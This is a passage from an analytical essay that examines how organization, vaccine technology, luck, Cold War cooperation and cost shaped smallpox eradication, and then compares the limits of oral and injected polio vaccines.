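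WHO knew little about how to put the idea into practice. Its 1967 handbook had seven pages on containment and disinfection. It recommended ironing both sides of every page of a patient's letters and then exposing them to formalin vapor for three hours. The official history, written partly by people who ran the campaign, says the handbook's writers had no practical experience of containment. Staff learned most of what they needed in the field. In Indonesia, they found that one worker could get a list of outbreaks over a wide area by showing the picture card in schools, because children between 8 and 12 knew which houses had smallpox.

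The strategy fits best under organization, since it used the same vaccine and needle and a health service could have adopted it much earlier. But learning to do it well took research. Without it, an organizer in 1960 with plenty of money and authority might have used both to vaccinate the same easy-to-reach people again.

### India from 1973 to 1975

By September 1973, smallpox was endemic only in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia. For years, India had reported a third to a half or more of the world's cases. Bad vaccine no longer explained India's share. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, India decided in 1969 to adopt the bifurcated needle and stop using liquid vaccine, and by 1971 every national program except Brazil's was using vaccine that met international standards.

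Poor reporting was a large part of India's problem. Reported cases fell from 84,902 in 1967 to 12,773 in 1970, but partly because a change in the reporting system discouraged reporting. Local health staff often suppressed reports of cases, and the reports they sent passed through a series of offices that delayed and sometimes altered them. By the time a team heard about an outbreak, the virus could have spread hundreds of miles. Investigators traced the source of 6,227 Indian outbreaks in 1974 and 1975 and found that 18% came from outside the state, compared with only 2% from outside the region in Ethiopia.

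In July 1973, Indian and WHO staff decided to borrow health workers from other programs and search for cases directly. For one week in each of October, November and December, the workers would visit every village in the four states that were reporting 93% of cases. Smallpox spread slowly in autumn, so the planners hoped to eliminate most outbreaks before the dangerous months from January to April. Each worker visited one to three villages a day on foot or by bicycle, and each supervisor oversaw five to ten workers. More than 120,000 people took part in each national search, which by one estimate needed eight tonnes of paper for forms, reports and posters.

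The first search found more than 10,000 cases. By the end of December the total was over 30,000. That was almost five times the number in the same months of 1972 and more than India had reported in any of the previous four full years. Much of the increase came from better searching, so the figures made the campaign look worse just as it was starting to work. A government that judged its health officers by reported cases would have had good reason to call off the search.

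Supervisors of this search reported that workers had covered 90% of villages, but surveillance teams checked separately and found that they had covered less than half. From then on, independent assessors visited 5% to 20% of places after each search, which in India eventually meant 3 million households in 107,000 villages. If workers had missed more than 15% of the villages in an area, they had to repeat the whole search there. WHO later lowered the limit to 10% and sent assessors to the places workers were most likely to have skipped, such as remote villages and those with many migrants or very poor people.

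In autumn 1974, searchers began visiting every house. They also advertised a reward for reporting cases. Most Indian states offered 50 rupees (about $6) at the start of the year, when some workers earned 10 rupees a day or less. The reward rose to 100 rupees by the end of the year. Health workers at first kept quiet about it because they hoped to claim the money themselves. The program solved this by paying two rewards, one to the person who reported the case and one to the health worker who investigated it. Foege writes in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that, in one survey, more people knew about the reward than knew the prime minister's name.

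Rewards for reporting cases mattered less in India than in Somalia. House searches found 62% of the outbreaks recorded in India in 1974 and 1975, investigations of known cases led to another 29%, and the public reported only 8%. In Somalia in 1977, the public reported 48%, because young nomads found it profitable to travel widely in search of cases.

Better searching exposed weaknesses in containment. Health workers who found cases also had to contain them, which discouraged them from looking, so the program gave the two jobs to different people. In May 1974, India had nearly 50,000 cases. Bihar state reported more than 8,000 in a single week, while strikes stopped trains and planes and fuel was short. Foege remembers 1,500 new cases a day in Bihar, although he dates this to May 1973. Teams were still vaccinating only a patient's household and about 30 households nearby. As the epidemic eased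 in the summer of 1974, staff examined outbreaks that had continued after containment and introduced the stricter system of guards, lists and overnight stays.

In 1974, 25% to 30% of Indian outbreaks produced new cases more than 20 days after containment began, but in 1975 only 5% did. India's last case occurred in May 1975, little more than 18 months after the first search.

India's campaign is the best evidence for the second premise. India had potent vaccine and the new needle before 1973 and still had large epidemics. Smallpox disappeared after the campaign introduced new systems for finding cases and containing outbreaks. The 1974 epidemic must have left some people immune, but smallpox had returned after earlier declines in India. The campaign also received more staff and foreign money, so the comparison can't separate the effect of management from that of resources. Both count as organization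 here, since the vaccine stayed the same.

### Coercion in South Asia

The campaign in India and Bangladesh also pressured people who didn't want vaccination. The historian Paul Greenough argues that staff there used intimidation and coercion in the final years, and that such methods can create resentment that damages later vaccination campaigns. The official history doesn't use those terms, but some of its details support him. Families hid people from the vaccinators, and teams nailed shut all but one door of a patient's house and guarded the one left open.

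In the campaign's defense, smallpox was killing about a quarter of unvaccinated patients in India, and anyone who refused vaccination could infect neighbors. Containment limited the pressure to accept vaccination to areas around known outbreaks and to a period of weeks, while compulsory mass vaccination would have applied it to everyone. The campaign needed the public's cooperation to find cases. Foege says contact tracers promised people they would face no repercussions for naming their contacts. In Ethiopia and Somalia, more patients agreed to isolation after staff began giving them new clothes when they recovered. Cohen, who reviewed 118 publications on smallpox, lists discouraging compulsory vaccination among the measures that helped programs win community support.

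These arguments justify isolating a sick person much better than they justify forcing vaccination on a healthy one, whom staff might have been able to watch for signs of illness instead. It is also hard to know how much coercion affected the outcome. More than 20 countries eliminated smallpox before 1973 with simpler methods, and so did much of southern India, so the strict measures were not needed everywhere. If they were needed in Bihar, "better organization" there included a power over villagers that other health programs may not have and perhaps shouldn't have.

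### How the program was managed

From 1974, managers in Asia counted active outbreaks instead of vaccinations or even cases. An outbreak stayed on the list until enough time had passed without a new patient, so a team could not clear it just by giving many doses. Managers also set targets for speed, such as discovering 75% of outbreaks within 14 days of the first case. India managed 57% and Bangladesh just over 70%. Staff used the missed targets to find faults in the system, and from early 1975 a senior epidemiologist investigated every outbreak that was still producing cases more than 20 days after containment began.

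WHO applied the same kind of checking to vaccine. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands agreed to test samples, and WHO arranged tests of more than 200 batches in 1967, up from 12 in 1965. The standard stability test took four weeks at 37°C. Isao Arita, one of the doctors in the Geneva unit, found that batches that stayed potent after an hour at 100°C also passed the longer test. This helped WHO cut the processing time for donated vaccine to six to eight weeks. Consultants visited laboratories in endemic countries to improve their methods, and by 1971 these regions were producing about 250 million doses a year. Vaccine therefore improved during the campaign partly because of management.

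Countries had considerable freedom in running their campaigns. WHO deliberately called its handbook a draft and encouraged staff to try other approaches. Foege, quoted by Cohen, described the result as "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth". In Ethiopia, which had few health workers, teams looked for cases at weekly markets because people walked 10 to 15 miles to attend. Local recruits in Ethiopia and Somalia, including some who couldn't read, were better at searching than educated city dwellers because they knew the land and the people.

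The Geneva unit tried to answer every request from the field within 48 hours, and most of its professional staff spent 50% to 70% of their time traveling. They also worked around WHO's bureaucracy. Henderson said one regional office was "unable to function as a good post office". He sent money and supplies directly to the countries that had asked for them and forwarded the paperwork to the office afterward.

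Schleiff, Olateju and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-pronged scoping review approach to understanding the evolving implementation*, compared 200 articles on the smallpox program with a much larger literature on polio. They concluded that the polio campaign adopted the smallpox program's record keeping but lost its lessons about flexibility. They also found that smallpox staff seemed to follow plans more faithfully than polio staff. Both findings can be right if smallpox managers were strict about the results they measured but let local teams choose how to achieve them.

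### What the program cost

The campaign cost $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, according to Jones & Bartlett Learning, or about $300 million over 13 years. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* records about $98 million in international aid. By subtraction, the endemic countries paid roughly $200 million, or two-thirds of the total.

| Payer | Cost, 1967 to 1979 (millions of US dollars) |
|---|---|
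| Endemic countries (estimated by subtraction) | about 200 |
| Donations through WHO's voluntary fund | 37.6 |
| WHO's regular budget | 33.6 |
| Direct aid from one country to another | 24.3 |
| Other United Nations agencies | 2.5 |

The United States gave $25.0 million of the voluntary and direct aid, Sweden $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million. These figures are approximate and undervalue donated vaccine, which most donors valued at $10 to $16 per thousand doses, although it cost an estimated $30 to $40 to produce in industrialized countries. Smith (2020), in *A Healthy Dose of Realism*, puts the full cost at less than $3 billion in 2020 dollars and agrees that poor countries paid most of it.

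The smallpox program was almost always short of money, although eradication cost about an eighth of what the world had spent on malaria between 1957 and 1975. In 1966 WHO expected to need $48.5 million in international aid over ten years, about half of what the campaign had received by 1979. Large cash donations began only in 1974. UNICEF gave nothing after 1972 because it was disappointed by the malaria campaign. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that he could not pay for the program there beyond April or May.

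### The last cases and the role of luck

Henderson later said that "success hung in the balance on many occasions". He had some reason to emphasize luck, because he was explaining why he doubted other eradication campaigns, but the events of the 1970s support him. East Pakistan had only recently become free of smallpox when civil war in 1971 drove about 10 million people into India. Health workers failed to vaccinate new arrivals at several refugee camps, including one of the largest. When the refugees went home to newly independent Bangladesh in 1972, they brought smallpox with them. The country recorded more than 10,000 cases that year, but later studies put the real number above 100,000.

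Bangladesh had reduced its known outbreaks to 78 by October 1974. Floods and famine then displaced hundreds of thousands of people, and by mid-May 1975 there were 1,280 outbreaks. The government assigned 12,000 people to work full-time on smallpox, with emergency money from Sweden and other countries. In August, assassins killed the country's president, and officials feared another civil war and flight of refugees, but the country stayed calm. Its last case, on October 16, was also the last natural case of variola major anywhere.

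Only the milder variola minor remained, in Ethiopia. Patients there often felt well enough to work and travel, many people in the highlands resisted vaccination, and fighters kidnapped teams and destroyed helicopters. Staff contained the last known Ethiopian outbreak in August 1976, and for seven weeks no country reported a case. Then Somalia reported a few imported cases in Mogadishu. The authorities knew of many more and for a time would not let WHO staff visit patients' homes or leave the city. Setting up an effective campaign took six months, and teams documented more than 3,000 cases before the last one, in an unvaccinated hospital worker, on October 26, 1977.

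The program also had good luck. Sudan's civil war ended in 1972, and the country stopped smallpox more than a year earlier than WHO staff had expected. The greatest piece of luck was that animals did not carry smallpox. If they had, the virus could have returned to people after every human case had ended, and good management could not have prevented it. In the early 1970s, researchers studying monkey tissue and wild animals isolated viruses that looked identical to smallpox, but scientists eventually found that these were laboratory contaminants.

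This history weakens the second premise if that premise means good organization was sure to succeed. Henderson counts seven global eradication campaigns, of which only the smallpox campaign succeeded. The same staff with the same methods might have failed if Bangladesh had gone back to war in 1975. But the program also recovered from several disasters it had not caused, usually by sending more people and money and searching harder. WHO's first smallpox program had neither the staff nor the money to do this.

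### Proving that smallpox was gone

WHO still had to convince governments that they could safely stop vaccinating. International commissions examined the records of formerly infected countries, generally at least two years after the last known case, and some countries had to spend a year or more on special surveys first. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a case it could confirm. Staff investigated about 50 rumors a year in 1978 and 1979, and most turned out to be chickenpox.

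The only confirmed cases in those years were the two from the Birmingham laboratory in August 1978, where the virus had traveled between rooms through an air duct. Other countries then became more willing to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by May 1980 only six laboratories still held the virus. A global commission concluded on December 9, 1979, that smallpox had been eradicated, and the World Health Assembly accepted its report on May 8, 1980.

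## Soviet and American cooperation and the incentives behind it

The Intensified Program could begin only after governments that distrusted one another had agreed on a goal and voted money for it. The Soviet Union proposed eradication and gave most of the donated vaccine, and the United States later gave more money than any other donor. Many people therefore credit the success to cooperation across the Cold War. Carroll argues in *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* that the key was "diplomacy, flexibility, and cooperation", since the vaccine was already old. But historians who have worked in the archives describe two powers that had different motives and often worked separately, and they find that the countries that had smallpox paid more than either of them.

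### The Soviet proposal of 1958

The Soviet Union withdrew from WHO in 1948, complaining that it sent too little aid to eastern Europe. In 1958 a Soviet delegation attended the World Health Assembly for the first time, in Minneapolis. Its leader, the deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* reports that Zhdanov wanted five years of compulsory vaccination in every endemic country and expected to eradicate the disease within ten. Where governments could not compel vaccination, he would accept the Leicester method of finding and isolating cases.

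The Soviet Union had practical and political reasons to propose eradicating smallpox worldwide. It had ended endemic smallpox at home in 1936, but travelers from Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Every country without smallpox had to keep vaccinating as long as the disease survived anywhere, and Zhdanov argued that one global campaign would cost less. The political reason was WHO's malaria campaign, which the United States largely funded and in which the Soviet Union had no role. Soviet officials saw that campaign as a bid for influence in poor countries. *Ethical Dilemmas in Global Vaccine Cooperation and Countermeasures*, by scholars at a Chinese naval medical university, adds that Soviet officials suspected the malaria campaign of serving American chemical companies. Americans suspected that the smallpox proposal was a way to spread Soviet methods and prestige.

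The Soviet Union promised 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine a year, and Cuba promised 2 million. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, found that Soviet officials had prepared for this by showing WHO headquarters a draft of their proposal in March 1958. The final version left out their request for a special smallpox section at headquarters. The Australian and Swiss delegates wanted endemic countries to commit resources before the Assembly approved anything. Ireland and New Zealand asked for a study of the costs, so WHO sent every member a questionnaire. Fifty governments replied, but some had no smallpox, and WHO's director-general admitted that he still knew too little about the money available.

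In 1959 the Assembly passed a resolution that called on endemic countries to start eradication campaigns at once but set aside no special funds. Manela writes that the American delegates kept silent in both years, while Paxton writes in *Pox vobiscum* that the United States and its allies opposed the proposal because they had already invested so much in malaria. Either way, they did not stop the proposal. Governments committed themselves to very little by agreeing to the goal, as the weak program that followed showed.

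### How the malaria campaign affected smallpox

The malaria campaign left little money for smallpox while malaria eradication still looked possible. In 1961 Peru proposed that WHO pay for smallpox work out of its regular budget. The chairman of the meeting pointed out that the Assembly had just committed funds to malaria for three years, and Peru withdrew the proposal.

As mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, American health specialists began to look for a disease they had a better chance of eradicating than malaria. In 1962 James Watt, who ran the international office of the US Public Health Service, asked colleagues for suggestions. One thought smallpox could "almost certainly" be eradicated, but malaria only "perhaps". Another thought it would be valuable to prove just once that people could deliberately eradicate a disease.

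The failing malaria campaign made American experts more interested in eradicating smallpox, but it made WHO's leaders more cautious. Candau, the director-general, was himself a malaria specialist, and he was less willing to attempt smallpox eradication because he feared that a second failure would do lasting damage to WHO's reputation.

The United States was already acting on this interest in 1963, when its delegate proposed that WHO spend $10 million from its regular budget on smallpox. Several African delegates supported the idea, but the Assembly did not adopt it. Bhattacharya and Campani report this episode, which fits poorly with the common account that American support began with President Lyndon Johnson in 1965.

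### Johnson's pledge and the vote of 1966

In 1965 the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries, and the United Nations had declared an International Cooperation Year. President Johnson's advisers wanted a cheap, uncontroversial way to show support for cooperation, and health officials suggested smallpox eradication. On May 18, Johnson announced that the United States was ready to work with other countries to end the disease by 1975. He called the technical problems "minimal" and said international cooperation could solve the administrative ones, such as vaccine supply and staffing.

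Johnson was in effect claiming that organization was the limit. He was too optimistic about the technology, since much of the vaccine in use two years later was still substandard. His statement also did not guarantee any money. Officials told skeptical Americans that health aid was justified because poverty and disease made people receptive to communism.

In May 1966 the Assembly had to decide whether to fund the program. WHO estimated the full cost at $180 million, 30% of which would come from international sources. Candau's proposed budget for 1967 included $2.4 million for the program and was 16% larger than the previous year's. Delegates from rich countries objected to the increase. Britain wanted to spend no more than $1 million on smallpox or else postpone the program. France and the United States proposed lower limits on the whole budget. The American delegates did so even though the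 budget would help to fulfill the pledge Johnson had made a year earlier. The Assembly rejected those limits, and Candau's budget narrowly won the required two-thirds majority with support from African, South American, Scandinavian and eastern European countries.

Candau's motives are disputed. Manela thinks he asked for a large sum as a negotiating tactic and did not expect to get it. Henderson remembered him as an opponent who worked behind the scenes against eradication. But Isao Arita, who later succeeded Henderson, remembered Candau defending the goal before WHO's executive board in early 1966. Bhattacharya and Campani cite this disagreement as a reason not to rely on the memoirs of one or two participants.

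### Henderson and the Soviet health ministry

WHO officials wanted an American to run the program, and Carroll writes that Candau wanted the United States to take the blame if it failed. Soviet officials were unhappy with Henderson's appointment because they had proposed eradication and thought a Russian should lead it. Henderson needed their vaccine, and at the next Assembly he approached the head of the Soviet delegation, Dmitry Venediktov. Henderson later recalled Venediktov saying that his government had "checked you out" and was satisfied that Henderson was an honest scientist. Venediktov could not formally promise vaccine for more than a year at a time, but he explained that once the Soviet economic plan included a production quota, factories were likely to keep meeting it.

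Henderson met both the Soviet and the American delegations before each year's Assembly. He also asked diplomats from both countries to press uncooperative health officials in endemic countries. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of specimens from the field. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson raised the problem privately and told his staff not to discuss such matters openly. This protected the supply and spared Soviet officials embarrassment, but it kept information from the countries using the vaccine.

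Henderson recalled only one real failure in the relationship. Staff often quoted a passage by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn about the "final inch" of a task, and the Soviet coauthor of the program's final report insisted on leaving it out. Manela found documents that suggest the relationship was more fragile than Henderson remembered.

Manela believes the cooperation lasted partly because Soviet and American leaders paid little attention to it. Once they had approved the program, they left it to mid-level officials who shared a faith in modern medicine. Smallpox aid was also a poor way to pressure other governments, unlike the food aid Johnson had used to pressure India. WHO gave both sides a neutral place to work and took credit that neither power would have given the other.

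### Which parts needed both powers

Setting the goal required a Soviet proposal, and all it required of the United States was not to block it.

Most of the donated smallpox vaccine came from the Soviet Union, which had been giving it for years before the United States took much interest. Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses directly to endemic countries. It also gave more than 298 million of the 465 million doses that countries donated through WHO from 1967 to 1984. The United States gave 190 million doses directly, largely to western and central Africa, and 2.4 million through WHO. Manela compares the Soviet total of nearly 1.7 billion with roughly 2 billion doses used in the whole campaign. The second figure must leave out most of the vaccine that endemic countries made themselves, because by 1971 they were producing about 250 million doses a year.

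The financial records credit the Soviet Union with $8.8 million, which makes this contribution look small. At the estimated production cost of $30 to $40 per thousand doses, 1.7 billion doses would have cost $51 million to $68 million.

The program also needed cash, and the United States mattered more than the Soviet Union as a source of it, both as a direct donor and as the largest contributor to WHO's budget. But Nellie Bristol's policy brief *Smallpox eradication* reports that 40 countries other than the two superpowers gave $28 million of the $64 million that came from outside WHO's regular budget. Sweden gave more than half of that $28 million. The endemic countries themselves spent about $200 million, more than all the foreign aid combined.

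Endemic countries, not the superpowers, decided who could work in the field and on what terms. Brazil's military government, which took power in 1964, wanted a smallpox campaign partly to gain international recognition. Yet in 1967 it let only three medical officers and a statistician from WHO's regional office join. Argentina signed an agreement the same year but insisted on using its own liquid vaccine, which was cheaper than the freeze-dried kind WHO wanted. India tested mass vaccination in one district of each state in 1960 and 1961, before starting a national program.

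Bhattacharya and Campani argue that histories centered on American staff leave out this kind of work. They criticize the historian Bob Reinhardt for passing quickly over the 1958 decision. UNC Press's summary of his book, *The End of a Global Pox*, calls the program "a complex exercise of American power". That description fits the American program in western and central Africa much better than the programs in Brazil or India, where the government kept firm control.

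There is some evidence of what each power could do without the other. From 1959 to 1966, WHO had Soviet vaccine but little American money, and its program was weak, although many countries ended smallpox on their own. In western and central Africa, the United States supplied much of the money, staff and vaccine, and the regional campaign succeeded. Manela concludes that the global program could hardly have started without both American funding and Soviet vaccine. This is plausible for a worldwide campaign, but the two governments could make most of these contributions separately. Close cooperation mattered most in improving the quality of Soviet vaccine and pressing reluctant officials.

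### Barrett's eradication game

Eradication is a global public good because every country benefits from it, whether or not it has paid. Public goods usually invite free riding, in which a country benefits while letting others pay. But in *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett explains that eradication is also a "weakest link" problem. The result depends on the country that does the least, so a country that fails to eliminate smallpox at home prevents the eradication it hoped to benefit from.

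An example with invented figures shows how this changes the incentives. Countries A and B can each keep smallpox under control indefinitely or spend $10 million to eliminate it. If both eliminate it, each saves $1.5 million a year in vaccination and illness. At a discount rate of 5%, which makes future savings worth less than present ones, each country's savings are worth 1.5/0.05, or $30 million, today. A country that eliminates smallpox alone has to keep vaccinating in case the disease returns, so its benefit is only $4 million. Its neighbor gains $2 million because fewer cases cross the border. The table gives each country's net gain, in millions of dollars, compared with both countries continuing to control the disease.

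| | B eliminates | B only controls |
|---|---|---|
| **A eliminates** | A: 20, B: 20 | A: −6, B: 2 |
| **A only controls** | A: 2, B: −6 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If A expects B to eliminate smallpox, A does better by eliminating it too, because 20 is more than 2. If A expects B to stop at control, A should stop as well, since otherwise it would lose 6. The same is true for B. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria: both countries finish, or neither does. Nobody has to force either country to finish, but each needs good reason to believe that the other will. A campaign can supply that reason by publishing every country's cases and checking them independently.

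Now suppose B is poor and would have to spend $35 million. If A eliminates smallpox, B loses $5 million by also eliminating it and gains $2 million by only controlling it, so B stops at control. Yet eradication would be worth $60 million to the two countries together and would cost them $45 million. If A pays B $10 million to finish, A gains $10 million and B gains $5 million. Any payment between $7 million and $20 million would leave both better off than they would be without a deal. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) gives a similar account of the real campaign, in which some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help and success depended on others providing it.

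Paying for that help is also a public good. Suppose a third country, C, would gain as much as A. Each would prefer the other to pay B, but either would still gain by paying the whole $10 million itself. Barrett therefore concludes that, in theory, free riding should not have threatened the financing of smallpox eradication. The financing nearly failed anyway. He quotes Henderson's figure that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the program's first seven years.

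One possible explanation is that several countries could each afford to pay, so each had a reason to wait for the others. The example also assumes that everyone knows eradication will work. Donors in the late 1960s had good reason to doubt this, because they had just seen the malaria campaign fail.

Barrett's earlier paper is less hopeful about eradication in general. As other countries eliminate a disease, fewer infections reach the last country that has it, which then has less reason to eliminate it too. That country also considers only its own savings, although its success would let every other country stop vaccinating. Barrett concludes that eradicating some diseases will require international institutions strong enough to enforce an agreement. His model assumes identical countries and a perfect vaccine, so it shows how this problem can arise but not how common it is.

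### What eradication was worth

Barrett's earlier paper, using information from WHO's official history, puts the benefits of smallpox eradication at about 90 times the costs. His 2007 paper puts them at more than 400 times. These ratios depend heavily on which costs economists count and how much they discount future benefits. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, a study of Guinea worm disease, gives the worldwide benefit of smallpox eradication as about $1,070 million a year. If that benefit continues forever, the results are roughly as follows.

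| Discount rate | Benefit per dollar of all spending ($298 million) | Benefit per dollar of international aid ($98 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $120 | $364 |
| 5% | $72 | $218 |

These calculations, which are not Barrett's, show how easily the ratio can change by a factor of five. With these figures, it comes near 400 only if the calculation excludes the $200 million that endemic countries spent. Even the lowest ratio in the table would make eradication an extraordinary investment.

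Estimates of what the United States gained vary even more. According to the Center for Global Development, the country saves the equivalent of its total contributions every 26 days. Bristol puts those contributions at $32 million, which would imply savings of about $450 million a year. But she also reports that the country spent only $15 million to $20 million a year on smallpox control during the 1960s. At that rate, the United States would have recovered its money in about two years. That would still be an excellent return, and it makes the slow start to donations harder to explain by self-interest alone.

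All these estimates assume that smallpox never returns. In Barrett's model, a world that has eradicated a disease faces no further risk and never has to vaccinate again. This is true only if nobody releases the virus from a laboratory.

### The Soviet weapons program

While Soviet factories were making vaccine for the campaign, the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. Manela bases this on a memoir by Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet biological weapons program, and on a history of smallpox by Jonathan Tucker. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such work but did not provide for inspections.

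The Soviet Union could benefit from both policies. Eradication ended the imported cases that Zhdanov had complained about. It also led other countries to stop vaccinating, which left their people more vulnerable to a smallpox weapon. Manela does not suggest that Soviet leaders supported eradication for this reason, and he explains their motives in 1958 without it.

WHO could check whether people still had smallpox and could test the vaccine that the Soviet Union sent. A government would have struggled to hide an outbreak for long, because the disease would have spread. But a government could hide a freezer of virus for decades without causing a single case. WHO had no power to search laboratories and relied on governments to declare what they held.

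The cooperation succeeded without any check on weapons because the campaign did not depend on one. Henderson was right to trust his Soviet colleagues to deliver vaccine, but he could not infer from their reliability what other parts of their government were doing. Manela does not claim that any of the specimens analyzed in Moscow reached the weapons program, but WHO could not have ensured that none did. Today one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia officially hold the virus, and the rest of the world still relies on governments' declarations that no other stocks exist.

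## What the polio vaccines can and cannot do

The argument's third premise is that polio has a working vaccine and that organization holds the campaign back. Both polio vaccines prevent paralysis in people who become immune, and most countries have used one or both to get rid of polio. But in the part of India where polio lasted longest, a dose of the vaccine the campaign relied on protected only about one child in ten. The same vaccine has also started polio outbreaks in places with low coverage. Whether such a vaccine counts as "working" depends on how often a campaign can reach every child.

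### How polio differs from smallpox

Smallpox was the easier disease to eradicate in every respect that the table compares.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Infections with clear visible signs | Nearly all | About 1 in 200 causes paralysis (type 1), or 1 in 2,000 (type 2) |
| R0 | Lower than polio's | From about 4 in wealthy countries to 30 in poor ones |
| Virus types | One virus in a severe and a mild form, with one vaccine for both | Three, and a person needs immunity to each |
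| Doses needed | One, repeated when protection fades | Several, and an average of 19 per child under five in northern India |
| Can the vaccine start outbreaks of the disease? | No | Yes, if it contains live virus |

The paralysis rates come from *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), and the R0 range comes from Fine. *The final stages of the global eradication of poliomyelitis* (Grassly, 2013) gives an R0 of perhaps 10 to 15 where sewage contaminates the water supply. *A Risk Management Approach to Global Pandemics of Infectious Disease* (Sparrow, Smith-Torino and colleagues, 2024) reports that one dose of smallpox vaccine protected people for up to 30 years. That estimate is generous, since protection had worn off among some older people in Lahore, but one dose was enough to contain an outbreak that would be over in weeks.

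The smallpox vaccine could have severe side effects, but it could not turn into smallpox because it contained a different virus.

### Why vaccinating around known cases is not enough

Containment worked against smallpox because infected people were easy to find, but most people with polio are not. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, the chance that *n* infections paralyze nobody is (199/200)^*n*. After 200 infections that chance is still 37%. The chance that at least one child is paralyzed reaches 95% after about 600 infections, or about 6,000 for type 2.

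Grassly writes that poliovirus can spread for several months, or even more than a year, before anyone detects it. By then the infection has usually traveled far beyond the patient's family and neighbors, so he rules out containment for polio. At the time he wrote, the recommended response to a single wild case in a polio-free country was to vaccinate 2 to 5 million children within four weeks.

Even children paralyzed by polio are hard to identify, because other infections and injuries can also cause sudden paralysis. Laboratories must look for the virus in two stool samples from each paralyzed child. The campaign was investigating more than 100,000 paralyzed children a year to find a few hundred with polio. Sparrow and colleagues describe how long this took in Gaza in 2024. Sewage samples collected on June 23 contained a type 2 strain similar to one found in Egypt the previous December. Doctors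 identified a paralyzed ten-month-old in July, and the laboratory confirmed polio on August 16.

Testing sewage can reveal the virus before it paralyzes anyone. By one estimate, testing a 400-milliliter sample can detect poliovirus when only one person in 10,000 is shedding it. But the method works best in cities where many homes share a sewer, and is little use in scattered villages. It also can't identify who is infected, so health workers still have to vaccinate everyone in the area.

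### The oral and the injected vaccine

The oral polio vaccine (OPV) contains live virus that Albert Sabin's team weakened by growing it repeatedly in cells and in monkeys. After a child swallows a few drops, the virus multiplies in the intestine much as wild virus would. The child develops antibodies in the blood, which prevent paralysis, and immunity in the gut, which makes it harder for poliovirus to multiply there and reach other people. Vaccinated children also shed the vaccine virus, which can immunize others. In an Indian trial that Grassly cites, 5% to 17% of infants developed antibodies in their first 60 days to virus types not in their own vaccine.

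A health worker injects the inactivated polio vaccine (IPV), which contains killed virus. IPV cannot cause polio, and unlike OPV it works well in poor countries. But it produces little gut immunity in a child who has never had live virus, so that child can still catch poliovirus and pass it on without becoming ill. Fine cites Israel, which changed from OPV to IPV in 2005. In 2013, wild virus spread there for months without paralyzing anyone, and Israel resumed using OPV.

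IPV is also more expensive and harder to deliver. Sparrow and colleagues give average prices of $1.80 a dose for IPV and $0.13 for OPV. Davis and Mbabazi (2017) note in *Challenges to global measles eradication* that polio campaigns often used laypeople to give the drops from house to house, while most measles campaigns, which require injections, worked from fixed sites.

OPV's main disadvantage is that it contains live virus. The three-type vaccine causes paralysis in about one in every 750,000 children who receive a first dose. Molodecky and Sutter estimate that it paralyzed 200 to 400 children a year before 2016. That was small compared with the 350,000 annual polio cases of the 1980s, but by 2012 the world had only 223 reported cases of wild polio.

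IPV can strengthen gut immunity in children who have already had OPV, although it is poor at creating that immunity on its own. *Comparison of IPV to tOPV week 39 boost of primary OPV vaccination* describes a study of 372 infants in Kolkata who were to receive three doses of OPV and then, at 39 weeks, a dose of either OPV or IPV. At 52 weeks, researchers tested the infants' gut immunity by giving them live vaccine and checking whether they shed it. The two groups did equally well, with 28% of infants shedding virus overall.

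### How well one dose worked in northern India

*New Strategies for the Elimination of Polio from India* (Grassly, Fraser and colleagues, 2006) examined why polio persisted in the states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar even though most children had received many doses. It found that the same crowding and poor sanitation that helped the virus spread also made the vaccine much less effective. According to Imperial College London's *New polio vaccine is three times more effective than standard vaccine*, one reason was that children in the area often had diarrhea or other infections that interfered with the vaccine.

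Grassly, Wenger and colleagues (2007) measured the protection from each dose in *Protective efficacy of a monovalent oral type 1 poliovirus vaccine*. They matched 2,076 Indian children who had type 1 polio with children whose paralysis had another cause, and compared how many doses each group had received. The more effective the vaccine, the fewer doses the children with polio should have received compared with the others. In the worst-affected parts of Uttar Pradesh, a dose of the standard three-type vaccine gave 11% protection against type 1 paralysis (uncertainty range 7% to 14%). A dose of a new vaccine that contained only type 1 gave 30% (19% to 41%).

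Figures for the whole of India support the low estimate. *Immunogenicity and efficacy of oral vaccines in developing countries* reports that by late 2005 the average child under five in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar had received about 15 doses, but only 71% of children were immune. In the rest of India, the average was about 10 doses, and 85% were immune. If every child had received the average number of doses, and every dose within each region had the same chance of working, that chance would have been about 8% in the two northern states and 17% elsewhere.

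The type 1 vaccine worked better because the three vaccine viruses interfere with one another in the gut, and type 2 usually outcompetes the others. Grassly cites a review of 32 studies in poorer countries, where after three doses only 10% of children lacked antibodies to type 2, compared with 27% for type 1 and 30% for type 3. This also helps explain why wild type 2 disappeared first, in 1999. After the type 1 vaccine came into use in 2005, the share of children under two in the Uttar Pradesh study who were protected against type 1 rose from 59% at the end of 2004 to between 76% and 82% two years later. But the campaign neglected type 3 for a time, and cases of it increased. India later used a vaccine that contained types 1 and 3.

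A better, single-type vaccine achieved what years of extra doses had not, which strongly suggests a technical limit. But part of the delay in getting that vaccine was a failure of organization, as with freeze-dried smallpox vaccine. The United States had used single-type vaccines from 1961 to 1963, and some countries used them until the 1980s, yet the campaign had been running for 17 years before it licensed a high-potency version for the places where the standard vaccine was failing.

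### How a weak vaccine makes the campaign harder to run

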